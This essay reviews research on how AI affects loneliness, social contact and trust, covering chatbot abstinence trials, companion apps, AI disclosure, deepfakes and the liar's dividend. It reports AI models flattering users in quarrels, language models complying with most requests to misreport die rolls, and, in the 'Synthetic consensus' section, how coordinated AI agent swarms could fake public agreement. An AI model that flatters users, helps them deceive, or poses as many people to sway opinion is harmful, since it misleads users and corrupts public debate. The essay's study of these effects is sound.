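Predictions about AI based on past technologies depend on which technologies are chosen. Evidence from broadband in Britain suggests that friendships are fairly safe, while evidence from television in Java suggests that even trust is at risk.

A more basic problem is that these technologies mostly carried messages between people, while AI can take a person's place in the conversation. Broadband may have left British friendships unaffected partly because friends used it to reach each other. People can talk to a chatbot instead of a friend, so the British result is only weak reassurance about AI. Television seems closer to AI because it also provided a kind of company to people who were alone, but it couldn't answer questions. A villager who wanted advice about a sick cow still had to ask another person, which she might not need to do with an AI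 assistant.

AI could also do less damage than television did, because it can save time as well as take it up. The treasurer of a savings club could finish the accounts in minutes, and a newcomer could write to her neighbours in a language she doesn't speak. Some clubs close because nobody will do the paperwork, and AI might keep those open, but it wouldn't help a club whose members would rather stay at home. The difference between Britain and Germany suggests that a technology's effect on social ties depends heavily on what people use it for. The first trial that paid people to stop using AI, by Zhao and colleagues, found that they became less lonely and had more social contact, which suggests that people don't automatically spend the time AI saves them with others.

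AI has also spread faster. According to Geraci and colleagues, broadband in Britain reached 18 percent penetration in its first five years and took another six to approach 80 percent. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and less than four years later most US adults were using a language model in a given week. The comparison somewhat favors AI, because broadband companies had to install equipment in thousands of exchanges, while chatbots run on phones and computers that people already owned. Replacing most human work is a much bigger change than using a chatbot and could take longer. But if it happened within a decade or two, people would have far less time to build new institutions than British workers had.

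The rapid spread of chatbots also makes their effects harder to study. Olken, and Geraci and colleagues, could compare places with better and worse access because those differences lasted for years. Chatbots became available almost at once to anyone with an internet connection in countries that allowed them, so researchers have few such differences to use.

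## Does using AI reduce contact between people?

Between May and July 2026, about 300 Americans were paid to give up AI assistants for two weeks. They met people in person more often than a comparison group did and felt slightly less lonely. This trial, by Zhao and colleagues, is the best evidence so far that everyday use of AI reduces contact between people. Several other trials found no such change, but most compared one kind of chatbot with another, so they couldn't have detected a reduction in contact that all chatbots cause.

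AI could reduce contact between people in two ways. Someone who spends the evening talking to a chatbot may not ring a friend, and someone who gets help from an assistant may not ask a colleague, friend or neighbour. Asking a person how to cook a dish or fix a spreadsheet often starts an unplanned conversation, which doesn't happen if AI answers the question. But AI could also increase contact if it helps people finish work early and they spend the extra time with friends.

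Using AI for help probably affects contact between people more than using it for companionship, because people use it for help far more often. Zhao and colleagues cite an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which practical guidance, information and writing made up 77 percent of use, while 1.9 percent of messages were about relationships or personal reflection. These figures leave out companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, where users talk to an invented character.

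### Two weeks without AI

Zhao and colleagues recruited 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and who would accept $40 a week to stop. They randomly assigned 306 of them to give up AI assistants for fourteen days. The other 319, the comparison group, gave them up for one day, which made it harder for them to guess what the study was about. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' accounts for messages sent to ChatGPT from other devices. The researchers relied on participants to report any use of other assistants on their phones.

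Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. This is a small effect. If the groups had started out equally lonely, a random person who gave up AI for two weeks would be less lonely than a random person from the one-day group about 53% of the time, instead of 50%. The increase in how often people met others in person was larger, at 0.18 standard deviations, and the two-week group also reported more social support. Their mood and working hours didn't clearly change.

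The result for time spent socialising is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract presents the increase as significant, but chance alone would produce an average difference that large about 8 times in 100. The gap between the groups did grow significantly over the two weeks.

People who gave up AI for two weeks worked about as much as before and saw more people. If they had been spending the time AI saved them with others, they should have worked longer and had less time for friends. Perhaps AI had let them do more work in the same hours. Or perhaps they put off difficult tasks until the two weeks were over, which they couldn't have done for a year.

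When the researchers asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, about 42 percent of the answers described an improvement and another 42 percent little or no change. Only 8 percent mentioned turning to people in place of AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or talking through ideas with colleagues, while 9 percent mentioned more free time or fewer distractions from spending less time on devices. So part of the effect may have come simply from less screen time.

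All these outcomes are self-reported, and people who have just given something up for two weeks may want to believe it did them good. But if that fully explained the results, they would probably have reported a better mood too. The sample is also selective, because people who felt they couldn't do without AI are unlikely to have accepted $40 a week to stop.

Dropout is more worrying. By the end of the two weeks, 26 percent of the one-day group had dropped out, compared with 14 percent of the two-week group, who had $80 to gain by complying. If the extra dropouts were the one-day group's busiest and most sociable members, those who remained would make the group look lonelier than it really was. To explain the whole effect, the extra dropouts would have to have been about 0.7 standard deviations less lonely than the people who stayed, even after adjusting for initial loneliness. That is a large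 difference, so dropout probably doesn't explain the entire result, but it could easily explain part of it.

Dolan (2026), in *A two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness and boosts in-person socializing*, points out that the researchers had planned the study to detect an effect of 0.30, three times what they found. When a study is too small to reliably detect an effect, the result tends to reach significance only if chance inflates the estimate, so the true effect may be smaller than 0.10. However, the researchers questioned each person several times, which makes the estimate more precise than a single comparison would. They also changed their main analysis after registering their plan, though a version closer to the plan gave similar estimates.

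Two weeks after the trial ended, when everyone was free to use AI again, the two-week group was less lonely than the one-day group by 0.16 standard deviations, a larger gap than during the trial. People in the two-week group said they were still using AI less, but the usage records that some of them shared showed no clear difference from the one-day group. They may have kept the habit of asking other people for things, or the larger gap may be due to chance.

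### Help at work

In October 2026, *Harvard Business Review* published a survey by Kate Niederhoffer and four co-authors of more than a thousand desk workers in 20 industries. According to *AI can weaken relationships between people* (Werdmuller, 2026), the main result was that people who turned to AI instead of their teammates reported at least 20 percent less trust and coordination in their teams.

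The survey compares different workers, so it can't show the drop that Werdmuller describes. Low trust might lead to AI use, since a worker who finds her colleagues unhelpful or unkind has good reason to ask a machine instead. Niederhoffer and coauthor Alexi Robichaux are also from BetterUp, a company that sells coaching to employers and stands to gain if they believe their teams no longer work well together. The result may still be true, but this is a reason to wait for a study that randomly assigns AI to some teams and follows them over time.

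Still, the paper's explanation is plausible. It is that people avoid asking colleagues because they fear looking foolish or don't want to impose, and that they underestimate how much they would enjoy the conversation. Asking AI instead lets them avoid the awkward moment, but they also miss the conversation they would have enjoyed. The person they would have asked loses something too, like the colleague in the earlier example of ten accountants.

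Two such people exchange more than information. In *The Last Human Job* (2024), the American sociologist Allison Pugh calls the work of understanding another person and making them feel understood "connective labour". Teachers, nurses, therapists and hairdressers do this as part of their jobs, though it seldom appears in a job description. It can also determine whether the rest of their work succeeds. For example, a patient who feels understood may mention an embarrassing symptom that leads to the right diagnosis.

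Pugh argues that employers make connective labour easier to automate when they break it into scripts and checklists. She also worries that richer people will keep paying for human attention while poorer people get machines. If she is right, a count of lost conversations understates the harm, because a brief exchange with a good teacher may matter more than an hour with a dull acquaintance. But a hurried doctor who types throughout the appointment does very little connective labour, and a machine that did the typing could leave more time for it.

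### Company from a machine

Estimates of how many young people use AI for company depend heavily on the question asked. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which about three-quarters of American teenagers had used an AI companion, and more than half did so at least a few times a month. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) puts the share of American teenagers who turn to chatbots for personal support at 12 percent. Many teenagers probably try a companion for fun and never bring it a serious problem. In a survey reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), 33 percent of British adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the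 past year, but only 4 percent did so daily. Most of these users chose general assistants such as ChatGPT.

Companion chatbots can relieve loneliness, at least for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2026) found that a session with a chatbot helped about as much as talking to another person. In their week-long trial, people felt less lonely after each day's conversation, and on most days they were less lonely than a control group. But loneliness also fell over the week in the control group. The researchers think this may be because the daily check-ins felt caring. Their analysis of the week also left out anyone who missed a day, and people who disliked the chatbot may have been the most likely to miss one.

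Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the University of British Columbia looked for a more lasting benefit and didn't find one (UBC, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, 2026). They randomly assigned 296 first-term students to one of three daily tasks for two weeks: texting a randomly assigned fellow student, chatting with a supportive AI "friend", or writing a one-sentence journal entry. Only the students who texted another person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal.

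These two results are compatible, because De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness immediately after a conversation and Li and colleagues measured it after two weeks. Li told 404 Media that people do feel better right after talking to a chatbot. In the same article, Dunigan Folk, another psychologist who studies chatbots, compared chatbots to junk food.

Kirk and colleagues tested whether a warmer chatbot would benefit users more. They adjusted a language model's internal activity to create five versions, ranging from formal to friendly. The friendliest version joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers then combined measures of loneliness and of ties to friends and relatives into a single social health score, and found no clear difference between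 people who used the warm versions and those who used the cold ones.

People did become more attached to the warm versions. They felt sadder when conversations ended, by 6 points on a 100-point scale, and were keener to have an AI companion in future. Yet the warm versions became less engaging over time, and their lead over the cold ones in engagement ratings fell from 11 points in the first session to 4 by the twentieth. Across all versions, 23 percent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which Kirk and colleagues treat as a possible sign of dependency. "Dependency" may be too strong a word for sadness at the end of a month-long study. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies that fell short of showing true attachment or addiction to chatbots or robots.

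The four-week trial by Fang and colleagues includes both an experiment and a correlation, which are easy to confuse. In the experiment, described earlier, the assigned mode and topic of conversation made no clear difference. The March 2025 version of the paper reported slightly less loneliness with voice than with text, but only after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot. Voice made people talk longer, about 6 minutes a day compared with 4 for text, so this adjustment undoes part of the randomization.

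People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier at the end of the study, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot, even after accounting for where they started. This is a correlation, because nobody assigned them to heavy use. For example, someone whose partner moves out in the second week will probably feel lonelier and talk to the chatbot more, without either causing the other. Average use was only about 5 minutes a day, a third of the minimum that Zhao and colleagues required.

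Surveys that follow people for longer also leave cause and effect unclear. Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, surveyed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries over twelve months. People who began using chatbots more for company later reported more loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later turned to chatbots more, but those who used chatbots more didn't become clearly less connected. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution. The results suggest at most that lonely people seek out chatbots and that chatbots might make some of them lonelier.

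Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. In the second survey, people who were more involved with their chatbots spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The paper's title presents this as AI companionship lowering well-being by reducing human contact. But the researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they can't tell whether the chatbot or the lack of company came first. How intensively people had used chatbots a year earlier had no clear direct link to their later well-being. Nearly two-thirds of the original group dropped out, mostly because they had left the website where the researchers recruited them.

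Zhang and colleagues also point out that when someone turns from friends to a chatbot, the friends lose company too, as in the earlier example of Ruth and Tom. They can't show this with their data because they surveyed only the users.

### Flattery and quarrels

AI could also weaken relationships without reducing the time people spend together. Chatbots tend to be sycophantic, meaning they agree with users and flatter them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 AI models on 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every case, but the models took the writer's side in 51 percent of cases on average.

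Cheng and colleagues then asked 800 people to discuss a real quarrel from their own past with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering chatbot became more convinced that they had been right, and were 10 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise mend things than those whose chatbot didn't flatter. In a second experiment, 804 people read about an invented quarrel and imagined themselves in it, and the reduction was 28 percent. The smaller figure is the better guide to real life, because people discussing their own quarrel know the other person and have something to lose.

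Both experiments measured intentions, so nobody knows whether fewer participants actually apologised. But if people do act on such advice, a few unresolved quarrels could reduce their contact with others more than many evenings spent with a chatbot, because friends who fall out for good lose all the time they would have spent together. People also rated the flattering chatbot more highly and were more willing to use it again, which gives companies a reason to keep it flattering.

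Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. People with a chatbot discussed a personal problem with it twelve times in three weeks. At the end, users of the flattering chatbot rated their satisfaction with their real social lives slightly lower than users of the neutral one did (5.5 against 5.7 out of 7), but they spent just as much time with other people.

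The researchers also asked how well people felt understood. Users of the neutral chatbot felt better understood by other people than by the chatbot, with an average gap of 0.56 points. Among users of the flattering chatbot, the gap was 0.13 points. In Pugh's terms, users felt seen without anyone having done the work of seeing them. Ibrahim and colleagues think this raises the standard by which people judge their friends, who get tired, misunderstand and have problems of their own. They also considered whether flattery makes users think worse of the people they quarrel with. In an extra study of 1,099 people, a single conversation with the flattering chatbot didn't make participants blame the other person more.

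Ordinary assistants may have a weaker effect than this. The researchers chose topics on which flattery could do harm, such as whether to end a friendship. They also used a second step to remove approving language from the neutral chatbot's answers, which made that chatbot colder than most products. Three weeks may be too short for dissatisfaction to change behaviour. People who enjoy their friends' company a little less might see them less after a few months, or they might get used to the chatbot and stop comparing their friends with it.

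### Why the results differ

The trials disagree partly because they compared different things. Zhao and colleagues compared people who kept using AI with people who stopped, and found a change in contact. Kirk and colleagues compared warm chatbots with cold ones, Fang and colleagues compared voice with text, and Ibrahim and colleagues mainly compared flattering chatbots with neutral ones. If every chatbot displaced the same amount of contact, these last three trials would have found no difference.

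Zhao and colleagues found that people who used AI for longer each day benefited no more from giving it up than lighter users did, but people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer did benefit more. It may take years for people to start turning to an assistant first when they need help. If so, a trial that gives people a chatbot for a month will miss most of the effect, which would help reconcile the trial of giving up AI with the trials of taking it up. But people who signed up for ChatGPT early may differ from later users in many other ways, so this explanation is still a guess.

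The clearest effect on contact comes from people who used AI mainly for practical tasks, so the evidence doesn't support the view that AI is harmless for practical tasks and harmful for company. The topic of conversation does seem to matter for mood. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who discussed emotional matters with a chatbot for a month ended up with emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than people who discussed politics. This difference is tiny, and talking about politics seems to have helped a little, so the emotional conversations may have done no harm.

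The type of user could matter more. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes survey research in which people with few social ties who sought emotional support from AI companions had lower well-being. According to SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026), Zhang Qiyang of Singapore Management University and colleagues argue that companions could deepen social inequality, because people with plenty of friends can use a chatbot to practise for real conversations while isolated people use it as a replacement. However, Ibrahim and colleagues found that flattery didn't affect people with weak social ties more than others.

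Even where the studies agree, they aren't fully independent. Diyi Yang's laboratory at Stanford worked on the trial of giving up AI, the survey of Character.AI users and the three-week experiments on flattery. Jeffrey Hancock worked on both the Character.AI survey and the workplace survey. Researchers who share methods and expectations can share mistakes, so a repeat of the two-week trial by an unconnected group would be especially valuable.

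The trial would also need to be much larger, because 625 participants are too few to distinguish a small effect on everyone from a larger effect on some. An average effect of 0.10 standard deviations could mean that everyone becomes slightly lonelier, which would hardly be noticeable in anyone's life. It could also mean that a fifth of users become lonelier by 0.50 standard deviations while the rest don't change, which would create a group of isolated people who can't be seen in the average.

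## Will people still trust strangers, messages and evidence?

Experiments show fairly clearly that people trust someone less when they learn that AI wrote her message or made her decision. People also trust that recordings show what happened and that many voices belong to many people. AI can now fake both the recordings and the voices, but it is much less certain how far this has damaged trust. Someone can lose one of these three kinds of trust and keep the others. For example, she may believe every video she sees and still doubt that a friend wrote his own birthday message.

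### When a machine decides for someone

In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025) had 2,905 people play five short games for money. ChatGPT sometimes chose in the partner's place. In one game, the first player could keep 2 units of money or send them to the partner, who would receive 6 and decide how many to return. Sending is a sign of trust, because the first player loses money if nothing comes back.

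When the partner was deciding for himself, 74 percent of players sent the money, compared with 62 percent when ChatGPT was deciding for him. Cooperation also fell in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. It dropped from 56 percent with a person to 49 percent with ChatGPT. A real person received ChatGPT's winnings in every case, so players were treating that person worse because a machine had chosen for him. Players who had used ChatGPT before reacted about as badly as those who hadn't.

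Some of this distrust was sensible, because ChatGPT tended to return little of the money that players sent it. But ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, so anyone who betrayed it for fear of being betrayed was mistaken.

In another version, players didn't know whether their partner had let ChatGPT decide. They treated the partner just as they treated a human, even though they expected many people to delegate, so the possibility of AI alone didn't reduce trust. This is only partly reassuring, because each player made one decision per situation and never learned how it turned out. People who lost money to hidden AI week after week might become more careful with everyone. The study also used a version of ChatGPT from early 2023, and people may expect something different from today's systems.

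### Admitting to using AI

People also lose trust when they admit that AI helped with their work. *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes 13 experiments that Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran with more than 5,000 participants. Students trusted a professor 16 percent less when they learned that he used AI for grading, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20 percent less. Saying that AI had only proofread the text or that a person had checked it didn't help. Trust fell most when someone else revealed the AI use.

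This gives people a reason to keep quiet about using AI. Suppose that admitting it lowers someone's trust by 16 percent and being exposed lowers it by 30 percent (an invented figure). Keeping quiet then preserves more trust on average unless the chance of exposure is above 53 percent. Few people who use AI to polish an email face a risk anywhere near that high.

*How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (Schilke and Reimann, 2026) examined why people trust someone less after learning that they used AI. In one experiment, 94 people read a letter in which a warehouse director dismissed a worker. Readers who learned that he had drafted it with ChatGPT trusted him 0.46 standard deviations less. They also thought him less typical of managers, less committed to his job and less authentic. The experiment was small, though a repeat gave a similar pattern. People especially expect personal attention in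 a dismissal, so the loss of trust may be much smaller when a manager uses AI to write a delivery schedule.

Disclosing the use of AI doesn't always lower trust. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes research in which readers trusted news articles less if they carried an AI label, even though they rated the articles as accurate and fair. In advertising, however, disclosure has both raised and lowered trust, according to *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026), though the evidence it reviews comes only from the United States, Britain and the Netherlands. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) cites a study of research abstracts in which disclosure made readers more trusting. Without a statement, they wondered whether a machine had written the text.

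Schilke and Reimann think the penalty for admitting to AI use may shrink as AI use becomes routine and people stop finding it odd. But the penalty is the gap in trust between people who admit to using AI and people who say nothing, so it would also shrink if everyone began to suspect the second group. The first change would be good news and the second bad, and an experiment that reports only the gap doesn't show which has happened.

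### Delegation and dishonesty

People may have good reason to be wary of a message from someone's AI. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid participants according to the number they reported after seeing a die roll, from 1 cent for a one to 6 cents for a six. Among participants who reported the rolls themselves, 95 percent were honest. Among those who wrote rules for what a machine should report for each possible roll, about 75 percent were honest. Among those who only set a dial on the machine between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15 percent chose full accuracy.

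The researchers argue that a vague goal lets people profit from a lie without telling one or even asking for one. This is convincing, but the drop from 95 to 15 percent probably exaggerates the change. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a participant who stopped one notch short of full accuracy counted as a cheat. The pattern still held when the researchers looked at the reported numbers instead.

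Most people instruct an AI in words rather than with a dial. About a quarter of participants who wrote instructions for the die task asked for some cheating, and they didn't clearly ask it of machines more often than of people. Human assistants followed only about 25 to 40 percent of the instructions to cheat fully, even though they lost money by refusing, while language models followed about 95 percent. In a second task, where cheating meant evading a tax that went to the Red Cross, the models followed about 60 percent.

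The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. Companies can also add prohibitions, but the only one that worked well across all the models was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed right after the user's instructions. Nobody can write a ban that specific for every possible lie. When someone needs clerks, assistants or accountants to help with a deception, any of them can refuse. If machines replace these workers, fewer people will be in a position to do so.

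ChatGPT cooperated without fail in one experiment, and similar models cheated on request in the other. The difference was in their instructions, which the person at the other end usually can't see. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that knowing a stranger is an AI doesn't tell people how it will treat them.

Sometimes even the sender doesn't know what an AI will write. During the 2026 US midterm campaigns, candidates' teams used AI to exchange text messages with voters, and sometimes to persuade them, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). Bayar warns in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters* (2026) that such chatbots may make promises the campaign doesn't endorse. A voter who receives such a promise learns nothing about the candidate's views, even though nobody meant to lie.

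### Effort as proof of care

Honest messages could also lose some of their value. Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour (2026) argue in *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling* that people value some texts partly for the work behind them. A careful letter of condolence shows that the writer spent time thinking about somebody else's loss. It is a costly signal, an action that proves a quality because it is harder for people who lack it. Someone who hardly cares will seldom spend an hour on such a letter. With AI, writing one takes little thought or typing, so the letter no longer proves that anyone spent time thinking about the loss.

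Suppose 100 people hear of a death and half of them care deeply. If a good letter takes an hour to write, perhaps 40 of those 50 write one, along with 5 of the other 50. About 89 percent of the letters then come from people who care deeply. If AI cuts the hour to a minute, perhaps 45 of the first group and 30 of the second will write. The family gets 75 letters instead of 45. The number from people who care deeply rises from 40 to 45, but their share falls to 60 percent. Each letter is therefore weaker evidence that its writer cares deeply, even if it was written without AI, because the family can't tell which letters those are.

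In this example the family loses information, but Gur-Arieh and Fazelpour think the writer can lose something too. Writing an apology normally makes a person consider what she did and how it felt to the other person, and this may change her. They also suggest that the effort can be part of what makes something an apology at all, just as a fan who buys a singer's signed book wants one the singer actually touched. Students at Vanderbilt University's Peabody College were upset when the college sent them a condolence email after a mass shooting with a note that ChatGPT had helped to write it, and they can hardly have been objecting to the wording.

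There are decent replies to this argument. Effort was never a very fair test of how much someone cares, because writing is much harder for some people than for others. Someone with dyslexia, or someone writing in her third language, may care a great deal and produce three stiff lines. People have also bought greeting cards with printed verses for generations, usually without giving offence, since the card mainly shows that the sender remembered. Friends can also show they care in other ways, such as visiting or bringing a meal.

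These replies work better for friends than for strangers. People can judge a friend's message against years of other evidence, or meet the friend in person, but when a stranger writes to ask for advice or to apologise for denting a parked car, they have little except the message to go on. Employers and publishers have the same difficulty with applications and manuscripts. If people stop inferring much from messages, they will probably rely more on people they already know, which would strengthen bonding ties and weaken bridging ones.

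### Can a recording still prove what happened?

Fake recordings have become cheap and common in American politics. According to Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million before the 2026 midterms, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 election cycle. One showed a Senate candidate laughing at cards that read "Death to America". In tests before the election, several chatbots produced realistic photos of a man stuffing ballots into a mailbox, according to an Atlantic article quoted in Political Wire's *The Many Ways AI Could Disrupt the Midterms* (2026).

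Yet Kotran (2026) notes in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* that Harvard's Ash Center found no deepfake by late October that stood out for significantly misleading any group of voters. Kotran had earlier predicted that deepfakes would set off a cascade of crises, so he was reporting evidence against his own prediction. Bruce Schneier of the Harvard Kennedy School also told PolitiFact that AI didn't drive the two big false stories of the 2024 campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about disaster relief after two hurricanes. Both spread widely without convincing pictures. The success of a false story seems to depend more on people wanting to believe it than on the quality of a forgery.

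The Ash Center's finding is still limited. It covers the period before election day, when last-minute fakes do the most damage. It would also miss fakes that circulated in private messages or were so good that nobody exposed them. And a fake can do harm without deceiving anyone, because people who know that a video of a politician they hate is fake may still enjoy it and hate the politician a little more. Daniel Schiff of Purdue University, who has studied thousands of deepfakes, told PolitiFact that they had seemed quite effective at stirring up hostility between the parties in 2024.

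Fakes probably work best in the first hours after a shocking event, before reporters have established what happened. AI-generated photos and videos spread quickly after the killings of two people, Good and Pretti, partly because people overestimate their ability to spot fakes, according to Biometric Update.

Disbelieving real evidence may do more lasting damage than believing fakes. If anyone can fake a recording, a politician can dismiss a real one as fake. Misinformation researchers call the benefit "the liar's dividend". Tech Brew (2024) noted that people increasingly dismissed real photos from the 2024 US campaign as AI-generated. In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the tactic with five survey experiments on more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned of a real politician's scandal and then read an invented response. A claim that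 the story was false won back some support for the politician when participants had only read about the scandal, but it hardly helped when they had seen it on video.

Video still counted as evidence when the experiments were run, but that was before convincing AI video became easy to make. There is a good chance the tactic now works better against video too, and the study is worth repeating to find out.

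Even then, the public could learn to ask who recorded a video and who vouches for it, much as courts require somebody to testify to where a photograph came from. People would then rely on the newspaper, court or witness behind a recording rather than the recording itself, so trust in institutions would matter more. This would work badly for people who trust no institution, and for a bystander who films a police beating but has no established reputation. Survey data also show that election officials, who regard public trust as their most valuable asset, fear that AI-generated content will undermine it (Bode and Groome, 2026, in *What We Now Know About AI and Elections*).

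### Synthetic consensus

People often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it. Suppose 100 residents comment online on a plan for a new road, and 40 of them are in favour. If one operator adds 50 invented residents who like the plan, support appears to rise from 40 percent to 60 percent (90 of 150). This is synthetic consensus, a false appearance of wide agreement produced by many coordinated AI personas.

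*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, Science, 2026) describes how this could work on a large scale. A "swarm" is a group of AI agents that keep stable identities and memories, pursue the same goal in different words, adapt to people's reactions, and need little human supervision.

An operator would begin by creating personas that pass for people, and most of what is needed already exists. In experiments, readers rated AI-written falsehoods as more human-like than those written by people. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and fabricated news outlets now influence political debate.

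Next, the agents would map a social network, find communities that might be receptive, and join them, using each community's slang and voicing its grievances. They would then introduce the same idea in many unconnected places and like one another's posts, so that it seemed to have support on both sides of politics. Simple botnets (networks of automated accounts) already repeat messages to make them look popular, but platforms catch them because they post near-identical text at suspicious times. A swarm could vary its wording and timing. Schroeder and colleagues describe this as technically possible, but they don't report a case of a full swarm at work. According to an Atlantic article quoted by Political Wire, swarms of autonomous agents carried out hacking attacks in the summer of 2026. Agents can evidently coordinate outside a laboratory, then, but hacking computers is a different task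 from persuading an online community.

Real people would then have to change their minds because they thought others agreed, and pass the idea on. The whole argument depends on this step, and the evidence for it is mixed. Language models have changed firmly held beliefs in laboratory conversations, but that doesn't show that apparent agreement among many people would have the same effect. In the best-known real operation, Russia's Internet Research Agency used human staff to run a large Twitter campaign in 2016. One percent of users saw 70 percent of its posts, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that human staff are slow and expensive, and that the agency may also have wanted to sow distrust. Both points are fair, but cheaper posts won't help an operator much if they reach the same small group of enthusiastic users.

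In the last steps, people learn about all this and react. They may stop trusting any opinion they read online, withdraw into private groups, or listen only to celebrities and verified accounts. They may also accuse real opponents of being bots, just as a politician can dismiss a real recording as fake. Schroeder and colleagues think the move to private groups has already begun. They see both good and harm in it, since conversation in small groups can be more polite but includes fewer people who disagree. An operator might even want to be caught, because exposure makes everybody more suspicious.

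These harms depend on how platforms and people respond. Platforms have some reason to act because they lose money if users leave in disgust, but fake accounts also inflate the activity figures that bring in revenue. People could also return to newspapers that are accountable for what they print.

People were faking mass participation before language models existed. In 2017, when the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on its internet rules, automated scripts submitted millions, many under the names of citizens who had no part in them. The agency could still read the arguments, but it could no longer use the number of comments to judge how many people cared. Fake comments can do this damage without changing anyone's mind, and AI makes it easy to do the same to any town council that takes comments by email. Some researchers want people to prove they are human before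 they post, which would create other problems.

### People and machines in one group

Bots can help people coordinate. Hirokazu Shirado and Nicholas Christakis, in *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments* (2017), had groups of 20 solve a puzzle in which each player had to choose a different colour from their neighbours. Players could see only their neighbours' choices, so groups easily got stuck. The researchers placed three bots in some groups. When the bots were in central positions and occasionally chose a colour at random, the median time to a solution fell by more than half. The random choices led people to change arrangements that suited them but blocked others.

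The same two researchers and Shunichi Kasahara found the opposite in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (2023). In this experiment, 150 pairs of people drove robotic vehicles by remote control in a game where somebody had to give way. Automatic braking made drivers more considerate while still leaving them to work out who would give way. Automatic steering settled that for them and stopped them from developing the habit of taking turns, even after the researchers switched it off.

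That difference seems important for personal agents, which companies now sell to consumers and which can send email or buy things for their users. If two neighbours' agents arrange who borrows the ladder on Saturday, the loan may go smoothly, but neither neighbour learns whether the other is generous or keeps promises. People usually learn to trust near-strangers through such small favours. But an agent that translates, or reminds its user to return the ladder, could make these favours more common. Schroeder and colleagues likewise expect that openly declared agents could help people who lack time or don't speak the language well to take part in civic life.

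Agents could also raise cooperation by cooperating more reliably than people do. In the games that Dvorak and colleagues ran, players cooperated less with ChatGPT, but ChatGPT cooperated so reliably in the prisoner's dilemma that average earnings rose. The researchers also tried to make ChatGPT act more like the person it stood in for by having that person answer seven questions, such as "selfishness or altruism?", but this didn't restore other players' trust. Seven answers give little information about a person, and an agent that has read its owner's email for a year might do better.

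When AI agents deal with each other's owners, trust will depend partly on how companies train the agents. *Social Priors* (2026) reports simulated trust games in which language models dealt with partners who had behaved well for ten rounds. Models with "antisocial" training sent $7.30 to an ordinary person but $3.70 to a person who used an AI assistant. Models with "prosocial" training sent about $8.60 to both. Researchers trained these models for an experiment, so the results show what is possible, not how products behave. But someone who was trusted half as much because she used an assistant, despite a spotless record, would have no easy way to find out.

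### Has trust in strangers changed since 2022?

There is no good evidence yet that AI has raised or lowered generalized trust. The share of Americans who said that most people can be trusted fell from 46 percent in 1972 to 34 percent in 2018, and it was still 34 percent in a survey that the Pew Research Center ran in 2023 and early 2024. The decline therefore came before chatbots, and the share held steady into their first year. But most Americans had never used a chatbot when that survey ended, so it is weak evidence about what has happened since.

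A small change would be hard to detect, because chance alone can easily produce a difference of 2 percentage points between two surveys of 3,000 people each. Olken found an effect of about 4 points for each extra television channel in Java. An effect that large should show up, but researchers would still have to separate it from the effects of inflation, elections and war, and from mere caution about faked voices.

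Trust games could give an earlier warning. Players in the experiment by Dvorak and colleagues treated an unknown partner as human. If researchers repeated the version with unknown partners every year with new players, a fall in the amount they sent would show that suspicion of machines had begun to make people trust strangers less.

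## Will AI bring opinions together or drive them apart?

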